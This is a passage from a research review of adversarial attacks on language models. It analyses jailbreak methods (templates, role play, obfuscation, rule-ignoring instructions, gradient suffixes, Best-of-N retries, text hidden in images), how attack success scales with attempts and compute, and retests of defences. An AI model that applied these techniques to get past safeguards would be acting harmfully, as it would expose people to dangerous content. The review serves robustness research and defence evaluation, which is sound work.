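The experiments covered five attacks on five open models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives medians over the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity measures how unnatural the altered question is. At a perplexity of 100, each token is on average as hard to predict as a random draw from 100 equally likely tokens.

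| Attack | Change to the question | Median success rate | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Synonyms for single words | 0% | 233 |
| GCG | Word swaps guided by the gradient | 5% | 695 |
| PAIR | Another model rephrases the question | 18% | 73 |
| SECA | Search over rephrasings that pass a meaning check | 33% | 99 |
| SRA | Up to three tokens added at the end | 46% | 61 |

Swapping words one at a time rarely works under a strict meaning check, and it produces the strangest questions. Rephrasing the whole question works better and reads more naturally. SRA's success is harder to interpret. In one example, it added the letter "A" to the end of a question about an earthquake, and Llama 3.2 1B continued with a list of multiple-choice options and picked a wrong one. The letter adds no information about the earthquake, but it suggests a different kind of task.

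On commercial models, they could use only attacks that need no access to the model's internals. SECA gave these results:

| Model | FaithEval, no attack | FaithEval, attacked | Success rate, FaithEval | Success rate, FailSafeQA | Success rate, ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 47% | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 42% | 52% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 70% | 25% | 24% |
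| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 38% | 57% | 16% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% | 36% | 57% | 51% | 40% |

The most striking result, GPT-5-mini's fall from 72% to 22%, is on FaithEval, a dataset whose documents contain deliberate falsehoods. A model that states the truth from its own knowledge therefore counts as unfaithful. In one published example, the document describes a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious, and the attack counts as a success because the model correctly calls the cancer transmissible. FailSafeQA (company filings) and ANAH-v2 (general topics) are closer to ordinary use. GPT-5-mini fell from 94% to 72% on FailSafeQA and from 100% to 76% on ANAH-v2.

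The samples are also small. The paper reports 100 questions per dataset, but every accuracy for the commercial models is an even percentage, which suggests that they were tested on only 50. GPT-5-mini's success rate of 70% would match 26 of 37 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 83%.

Two people checked the judge on 150 examples. Their agreement with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 and 0.86 for faithfulness but only 0.68 and 0.64 for equivalence. The search also keeps only the rewrites that a model classifies as equivalent, so it can select rewrites that the model has misclassified. At least four of the paper's nine worked examples arguably change the question. One replaces the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake with the "leading theory", although, according to the document, the suspected cause changed within days. Another replaces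 the "total number of shares" with the meaningless "total number per share". The true success rates are probably lower than those in the table, and perhaps much lower.

In about 23% of the successful attacks on commercial models, the failures included refusing, hedging or claiming that the document lacked the answer. Such responses are unhelpful but less dangerous than confident falsehoods. Reasoning errors were more common, at 29% for SECA and 36% for PAIR.

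### Reordered text and unstable outputs

There is much less evidence on word order. One attack in a confidence experiment described below swaps neighbouring words, but it also deletes words and substitutes synonyms, so its results don't isolate the effect of order.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses "input sequence variations" to mean mainly injected instructions and hidden triggers planted during training, rather than reordered text. But the thesis proposes a stability measure that could also apply to reordered text. At each step of an answer, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after a small change to the input. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no possible token in common. If two tokens had probabilities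 of 90% and 10% before the change and 50% each after it, the divergence would be about 0.15. Low divergence doesn't mean an answer is correct, since a model can be consistently wrong.

Maloyan's main remedy for attacks on judge models is a committee that decides by majority vote. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time on Gemma 3 4B alone and 19.3% of the time on a committee of seven different models. The variety is essential because the committee has to include models that are harder to fool than Gemma. If all seven resisted the attack only 26.2% of the time, as Gemma did, and erred independently, a majority would resist it only about 8% of the time.

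### Irrelevant sentences

An attack can cause wrong answers by adding text to a question while leaving its original wording intact. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added content-free phrases to questions for a model that answered by choosing operations such as "next" and "min". Four phrases containing words that triggered the wrong operations cut the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases without such words cut it only to 27.1%, so the model was reacting to keywords.

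Modern models are much harder to distract this way, but how much harder depends on what counts as irrelevant. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added clauses meant not to affect the answers to school maths problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models did far worse.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems, and these produced a similar drop. GPT-5.5 checked whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. In one rejected clause, goods had cost €12 "last month", which leaves some doubt about which price to use. On the accepted problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

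The study concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But the change of questions explains more of the difference than progress in the models does, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o also did well on the accepted problems. The filter may also have removed some fair problems, since one language model may label as ambiguous the same clauses that mislead another. With a second model as the filter, 36% of the clauses were accepted instead of 12%, and the results were still indistinguishable from chance.

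Other recent tests still find large drops in accuracy. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that two distracting additions to Bangla school problems lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. Given the results of the 2026 audit, the additions need checking before this drop can count as evidence of poor reasoning.

Rajeev and colleagues developed CatAttack to find sentences that could make a model answer wrongly when added to any maths problem. They settled on advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. In one example, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 7/128 to a probability problem about coin flips, but answered 7/32 when the remark about cats was added.

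They tested the three sentences on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. However, the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. With three tries and a 1.5% chance of error on each, the expected rate is

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%,

even if the sentences do nothing. The same calculation gives about 8% for the smaller model. Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the rate expected by chance is really somewhat lower, but the reported tripling is weak evidence of an effect.

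The results for single sentences are more informative. Adding each sentence on its own multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the order in which the paper introduces the sentences, the remark about cats had no effect on R1, although the abstract claims it more than doubles the chance of an error. The question suggesting a wrong answer had the largest effect, but it isn't really irrelevant. In one geometry problem, R1 ran into a contradiction and chose 175 because the problem had suggested it.

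Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports that the conference version also covers Qwen 3 and Phi-4, with increases of up to 700%. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a 700% increase could mean a rise from 0.5% to 4%. The 2026 rerun of the school maths test is the closest thing to a replication on stronger models, but it used different sentences.

### Longer answers

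A distracting sentence can also make a model write far more, which costs money and time even if the answer is right. Rajeev and colleagues measured how often responses to altered problems exceeded a multiple of their original length:

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
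| Smaller model trained on R1 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

In the geometry problem, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. The rates in the table don't separate the effect of the sentences from ordinary variation, because a reasoning model may write much more on a second attempt at the same problem. Running the unaltered problems repeatedly and scoring the responses against the same limits would show how much ordinary variation contributes to the rates.

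### Stated confidence

Users often rely on a model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Such estimates are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To compute the calibration error, testers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right (60%). The calibration error is

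0.6 × |90 − 75| + 0.4 × |60 − 60| = 9 points.

If an attack reduces the first group's accuracy to 50% and its stated confidence to 85%, the confidence is still 35 points too high, and the error rises to 0.6 × 35 = 21 points.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small edits that would lower the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. They used three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. Replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence by 5.8 points on average and changed 22% of the correct answers. Random substitutions, swaps of neighbouring words and deletions lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42% of the correct answers.

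The answers were often less stable than the model's confidence in them. When GPT-3.5 used step-by-step reasoning on medical exam questions, random edits changed 24% of its right answers but lowered its average confidence only from 96.6% to 94.8%, so a user would have had almost no warning. Some of the changed answers may be legitimate, because deleting a word can alter a question. The attacks also aimed to lower confidence, whereas an attacker who wanted to mislead someone would try to raise confidence in a wrong answer.

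Token probabilities may be a better warning sign than stated confidence. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that the more distracting text they added, the more uncertain models' outputs became. But that was a different experiment with different models, so it doesn't show that token probabilities would have caught the errors that stated confidence missed.

### Do stronger models and longer reasoning help?

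Lee and colleagues added three kinds of text to questions from 11 datasets: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and passages that a language model had written to resemble the question. For most models, the model-written passages lowered scores the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, and the average for a small model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell by about 80%, from 32.4 to 6.3.

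These are harmonic means, which one very low score can drag down. The small model's mean fell so far mainly because it scored 0.8 on one set of customer-service tasks. With ordinary averages, its loss is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%. The damage also depends on the task. Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths.

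In Lee and colleagues' tests with lookalike passages, the four models that scored highest without distractors lost between 30% and 38%, while the other three lost between 41% and 81%. Capability seems to help, though there was no simple pattern among the top four, and Lee and colleagues stress that high clean scores don't guarantee robustness. Sharma and colleagues found no general trend with model size in their rewording attacks, but their open models were all small.

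The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. On Bangla maths problems with distractors, *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points while one ordinary model lost 41, though the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning may cause errors, but hard questions also produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Question difficulty is also a possible confounder in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), which found that models trained to reason mention irrelevant details of a picture more often than their base models, particularly in wrong answers.

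OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives better evidence because it varied the amount of reasoning for the same questions. The attacker could insert text into a marked section of arithmetic and maths problems, for example to make the model answer 42, and the model had instructions to ignore that section. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the model used more computation to answer, although there were exceptions.

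That setting is easier in one important way, because the untrusted text is already identified. With a plausible passage or a suggested answer, the model must first determine whether the text is relevant, and more reasoning may give it more chances to use the text as evidence. Training can improve this judgement. When Lee and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for both identifying the useful material and answering correctly, its average score with lookalike passages rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, and changing the prompt raised it only to 25.0.

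## Jailbreak experiments: attempts, compute, model size and training

Jailbreak experiments combine a list of forbidden requests, an attack method, a limit on attempts and a judge. The lists are short, and many studies use just 100 to 200 of HarmBench's requests. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, and StrongREJECT includes its own forbidden questions and the judge described earlier.

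Jailbreak attacks fall into a few families. A template puts any request into a ready-made frame, such as a role for the model to play. Rewriting attacks, such as PAIR, use a second language model to reword the request. Gradient search, as in GCG, needs the target model's weights and looks for a suffix, a string of tokens to add to the end of the request. Obfuscation disguises the wording, for instance with a code or a rare language, in the hope that the model will understand the request but not refuse it. Other attacks spread a request over a conversation, or divide it between text and an image so that neither part looks harmful alone.

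Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models and found that token use varied widely. On Llama 3 8B, it ranged from about 900 tokens per request for a fixed template to 444,000 for a search guided by token probabilities. No attack worked best on every model. One that disguises the request as a harmless task succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none to Qwen2.5-Max. Another, which works through a conversation, succeeded on 35.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 73% to Qwen2.5-Max.

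### Success and the number of attempts

In the same tests, Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes random changes to the characters of a request, succeeded on 4.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attack, reported a 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing 10,000 attempts per request. The two sets of tests differed in the amount of compute as well as the model. Xu and colleagues report that the attack used an average of about 29,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B, enough for perhaps a hundred attempts.

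Hughes and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the responses and people reviewed every one it flagged, so these figures are more reliable than most that count a request as successful if any of many attempts works. A response counted as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With altered requests, the rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The rate after 10,000 attempts was 89% on GPT-4o, 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with the optional safety filter off, and 52% on a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content.

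On three commercial models, the random changes succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 repeats of the plain request. But a prompt's success was still mostly luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful.

They fitted the growth in success with a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how it works. With natural logarithms, −log(0.41) is 0.89 and −log(0.78) is 0.25, which gives a b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the left-hand side by about 1.9, so the curve passes through 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final rate, they were wrong by 4.4 points on average for text,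 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. For the models that ended with high success rates, the predictions were consistently too low.

For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails drops faster than a power law. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the power law comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, so the average depends more and more on the hard ones that remain. The average follows a power law if the number of very hard requests itself follows one.

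Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α describes how many requests are nearly unbreakable. From a test with n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

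success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests fall within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. (The paper states at one point that a small α means fast growth, but its formula gives the opposite.)

The tests used three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. Forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on results from 100 attempts, were off by 1.7 points on average. A simpler method, which treats a request that has failed 100 times as unbreakable, was off by 12 points. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse than a trained suffix generator at one attempt, overtook it at about 15, and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. However, the forecasts predict what the judge will count as a success, including false positives, which accumulate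 over many attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent therefore grows with the number of attempts. With Biroli's fit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of unbroken requests is about 37% after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law through the first two points would give 1.3% at 10,000. This is consistent with the forecasts of attack success by Hughes and colleagues, which were too low for the most vulnerable models.

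An earlier study reported that success eventually grows exponentially. Biroli attributes this result to small test sets. Once only a few hard requests remain, the average behaves like a single request, and the chance of failure drops exponentially. The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which a user of a closed model can't do. Either curve may be good enough to forecast success at ten times as many attempts, but the two diverge when extrapolated from a hundred attempts to a million.

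### Searching for a better prompt or asking again

An attacker can spend effort on improving a prompt or on drawing more responses to it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 HarmBench requests. One step of GCG takes as much computation as drawing 92 responses of 256 tokens. GCG usually runs hundreds of steps and then draws one response, and that response takes less than 0.01% of the total computation. The table shows the results of drawing 50 responses after 250 steps.

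| Model | One response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when one response is drawn from each model, but less safe when 50 are drawn. Across five attacks, drawing more responses raised the success rate by up to 37 points for the same computation, or reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation.

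Beyer and colleagues also found that only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts as the search went on. For the other attacks, much of the apparent progress came from repeated attempts. Even GCG mainly made refusals rarer, without making the other responses more harmful. With no attack, requests to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 46% of the time with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000.

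All these success rates come from the StrongREJECT judge. In the audit described earlier, people rejected nearly four in five of the successes flagged by a judge of this kind, so part of Gemma's jump from 20% to 87% may be false positives. The saving in computation is probably more reliable than the success rates, because it depends mainly on how little computation a response takes compared with a search step.

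### Counting computation instead of attempts

A limit of ten attempts treats a template and a gradient step as equal, although the gradient step may need dozens of times as much work from the target model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with P parameters over L tokens takes about 2PL operations. Each step of their gradient search runs the target on 128 candidate suffixes and computes a gradient, which they count as three more runs. With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, that comes to

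131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 183 trillion operations,

or 183 TFLOPs. A template attempt needs only the target's response and a verdict from the judge.

The risk-compute curve has one point for each limit on attempts, from zero to ten. The vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within that limit, and the horizontal axis shows the average computation used per request, with each attack stopping at its first success. The computation needed for 50% success is read from the first point where the attack has succeeded on at least half the requests. For example, if that point is at four attempts, with 55% success and an average of 50 TFLOPs, the computation needed is 50 TFLOPs. If the curve never reaches half, the computation needed counts as infinite.

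The experiments used 200 HarmBench requests. Every experiment was repeated ten times, and Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses. The table gives the compute needed for a 50% success rate, in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
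| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, before alignment | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
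| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5 7B, templates reach 50% success with about one-eighteenth of the computation that gradient search needs. The success rates after ten attempts, 94% and 73%, barely reflect this difference in computation. The models' rankings were nearly the same on JailbreakBench.

The gradient search ran for ten steps, compared with the 500 that Huang and colleagues gave GCG, so "not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. Each step also sampled a single response, and the results of Beyer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the same success with much less compute by sampling more. The absolute compute figures are doubtful too. By the paper's own formula, one pass of the judge over the reported 1,800 tokens or more takes at least 29 TFLOPs, but the table lists 8.2 TFLOPs for the entire template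 attack on the smallest model. The paper's other summary measure, "average efficiency", is hard to interpret because its formula gives an average success rate while the table lists success per TFLOP.

### Does a larger model resist better?

Reaching 50% success against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much compute as against the 0.5B version with gradient search, and 2.8 times as much with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

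Most of the 20-fold rise in compute, however, comes from running a bigger model. The 7B version has about 15 times as many parameters, so each search step takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. Extra searching accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.3. Beyer and colleagues avoid this effect by dividing compute by the number of parameters when they compare models. The 7B version was somewhat harder to break, since the share of requests broken in ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Compute for template attacks rose less, partly because it includes running the judge, which takes about the same amount whichever model is under attack. Success after ten template attempts hardly changed.

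Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open models from five developers. They sent each model 250 prompts and collected one response to each. The prompts came from five families, with 50 in each: direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, instructions to ignore the rules, and obfuscation. The language model Phi-4 labelled the responses, and the main measure counted both harmful and partly harmful ones. For comparison, they also used a simple rule that counted any response without a known refusal phrase, unless it was very short.

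| Model | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the worst model by the simple rule, the second best by the main measure and the best if only fully harmful responses count. Much of the difference arises because the rule searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it counted 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals, which had curly apostrophes, as successful attacks.

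Larger models tended to have lower rates on the main measure, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12). Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show that. A correlation would have to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong relationship would often go undetected. The correlation also changes sign, to about +0.3, if only fully harmful responses count. Nobody had fully validated the judge against human labels, and an early check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Phi-4 was also both the judge and one of the models tested.

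These results are compatible with the 20-fold figure. Niloy and Rahaman measured how often a single response was harmful, without counting computation, and ran no gradient search. Their attacks are closest to the templates of Ehghaghi and colleagues, for which model size made little difference. They also compared models from different developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size, whereas the Qwen2.5 models come from one family. Xu and colleagues reported similar results. Averaged over 13 attacks, the success rate was 62% on Qwen3-235B and 42% on Llama 3 8B, which has about one-thirtieth as many parameters.

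### What training changes

Tulu 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released the model after every stage. They trained a base model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for tasks whose answers a program can check. The base model complied with every request. Of the later versions, the one trained only on example answers was the most robust against all three attacks. The success rate of the template attack was 50% for that version, 67% after preference training and 90% after the final stage.

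Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training had too few adversarial examples and that the last stage rewarded correct answers at the expense of refusals. They didn't test either explanation, and Tulu 3 is only one family of models. The success rates also can't show whether the earliest version recognised harmful requests better or just refused more often. Still, a developer who tests for jailbreaks after the first stage and then continues training could release a model that is much easier to jailbreak than the one tested.

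Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. It cut the success of rewriting from 98% to 75%, barely changed the success of templates, and raised the success of gradient search from 36% to 67%. A test with rewriting alone would have shown only a clear improvement. The training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which resemble rewritten prompts much more than the suffixes of odd tokens that gradient search produces. That may explain why the protection didn't extend to gradient search, but not why the model became more vulnerable to it.

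The protection also varied by subject. With templates, reaching 50% success on the safety-trained model took about five times as much effort for harassment as for cybercrime. As with other comparisons between categories, the choice of test requests may explain some of this difference.

### Attacks carried over to closed models

Ehghaghi and colleagues imitated an attack on a closed model by running their gradient search on Qwen2.5 0.5B and trying the resulting suffixes on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes worked on 15% of the requests, and searching longer on the small model stopped helping after a few steps.

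Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, did better with a search that keeps the prompt readable and accepts any response with the meaning the attacker wants, instead of requiring one fixed opening. Its success rate averaged 99.7% over 26 open models, but was 46.7% on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on GPT-5, which are closed models. Plain requests already succeeded 16.3% of the time on GPT-4.1, so the attack added about 30 points there. They never succeeded on GPT-5.

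The headline success rate of 18.7% on GPT-5 is the highest from tests of four values of one search setting; the lowest was 1.7%. A separate content filter in Microsoft's Azure service also stopped some attempts, so the figure describes the model and the filter together, and the rate for GPT-5 alone could be higher. Lian and colleagues write that the model had often begun a harmful response before the filter cut it off. But the error message they quote attributes the block to the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the model had started to comply.

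### Requests divided between text and image

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) released 47,524 ready-made attacks on vision-language models, each combining text and an image. They built the attacks on six open models, from a collection of 7,826 harmful requests. For testing, they selected 1,100 attacks from each of five methods and had an automated classifier judge the responses.

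BAP adapts the image and the text together, and IDEATOR works through a conversation. The other three methods (MML, FC-Attack and CS-DJ) put harmful text inside the image. FC-Attack, for example, draws it as a flowchart.

| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC-Attack | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9% | 30.5% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% |
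| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7% | 26.1% | 14.6% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.0% | 27.4% | 96.1% | 18.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39.8% | 18.8% | 86.1% | 77.3% | 69.4% |

MML is the most effective attack on GPT-5.5, Gemma and Qwen, and CS-DJ is the most effective on the other five models. MML's success rate ranges from 2.8% to 96.1% across the models. Gemma would look like the safest of the eight if tested only with FC-Attack, and the least safe if tested only with MML.

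The high success rates for text inside images fit the earlier suggestion that pictures of written instructions transfer better between models than optimised noise does. Hughes and colleagues had weaker results in 2024 when they printed requests in images in varying styles. They reached a 56% success rate on GPT-4o, but only after 7,200 attempts, and plain text worked better.

From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, MML's success rate fell by 53 points and BAP's rose by 36, while the average over the five attacks barely changed, from 44.3% to 43.5%. Part of the change in individual attacks may come from how they were tested. The percentages for MML don't all fit the fixed sample that the paper describes, so the two versions may have faced different attacks. Empty responses counted as failed attacks, and the Claude models returned more of them than the others, probably because of a separate filter. The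 classifier also counted harmful passages inside long and otherwise cautious answers as successes. This raises the measured success rate for models that usually give some answer, such as OpenAI's, relative to models that return nothing.

### What a fixed set of attacks can establish

The success rate of the strongest attack in a set, rather than the average over the set, gives a minimum for the model's vulnerability, provided the responses really are harmful. In *PHANTOM*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed 43.5% of the time on average, but an attacker who chooses CS-DJ succeeds about 75% of the time. An attacker who can try all five methods on the same request should do at least as well.

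Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones. Lian and colleagues tried six existing attacks on GPT-5, and all six scored 0%, but the new attack succeeded on nearly a fifth of the same requests. Even a broad set of existing attacks misses weaknesses like this, because the attacks are older than the model. Developers can train against published attacks and test requests, which improves the model's score without necessarily making it harder to break in other ways. Xu and colleagues ran two checks for this and concluded that exposure to HarmBench can't fully explain the better results of newer models.

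Fixed sets of attacks work best for comparing two versions of one model, with the same requests, number of attempts and judge. Testers can then find a loss of robustness that an average would not show, as they did with gradient search on the safety-trained Qwen3-4B. To support a claim that a defence works, testers also need attacks designed against it.

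## Defences: repeat tests by adaptive attackers, and mathematical guarantees

Developers usually test a new defence on existing attacks, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts or GCG with its standard settings. Researchers developed those attacks against older models without the defence, so a low success rate only shows that the defence stops attacks made for a different target. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and looks for inputs that get past it.

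Fixed tests can also overrate a defence if the developer trained it on the same attacks or if the judge resembles the defence. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, describes the extreme case of a defence that runs the test's judge on every response and blocks whatever the judge flags. This defence would get a perfect score but still let through every harmful response the judge misses.

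Retests had already broken many defences for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's errors in place, and the retest broke six of these completely and one partly. Developers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke 13 published defences whose developers had tried this. The same year, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had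 reported for all but one. AutoAttack became a common baseline, though they proposed it only as a minimum test for new defences.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences for language models. The majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and the retest got above 90% against most of them. The defences were of four types:

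- Prompting defences change the text around the request. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that an automated search has chosen to prevent harmful replies.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate models that check text for attacks. The four tested were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
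- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises the alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways. The first used gradients, as GCG does. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third kept a pool of candidate attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro improve the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per test case. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people searched for attacks, with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they expected to work best on each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

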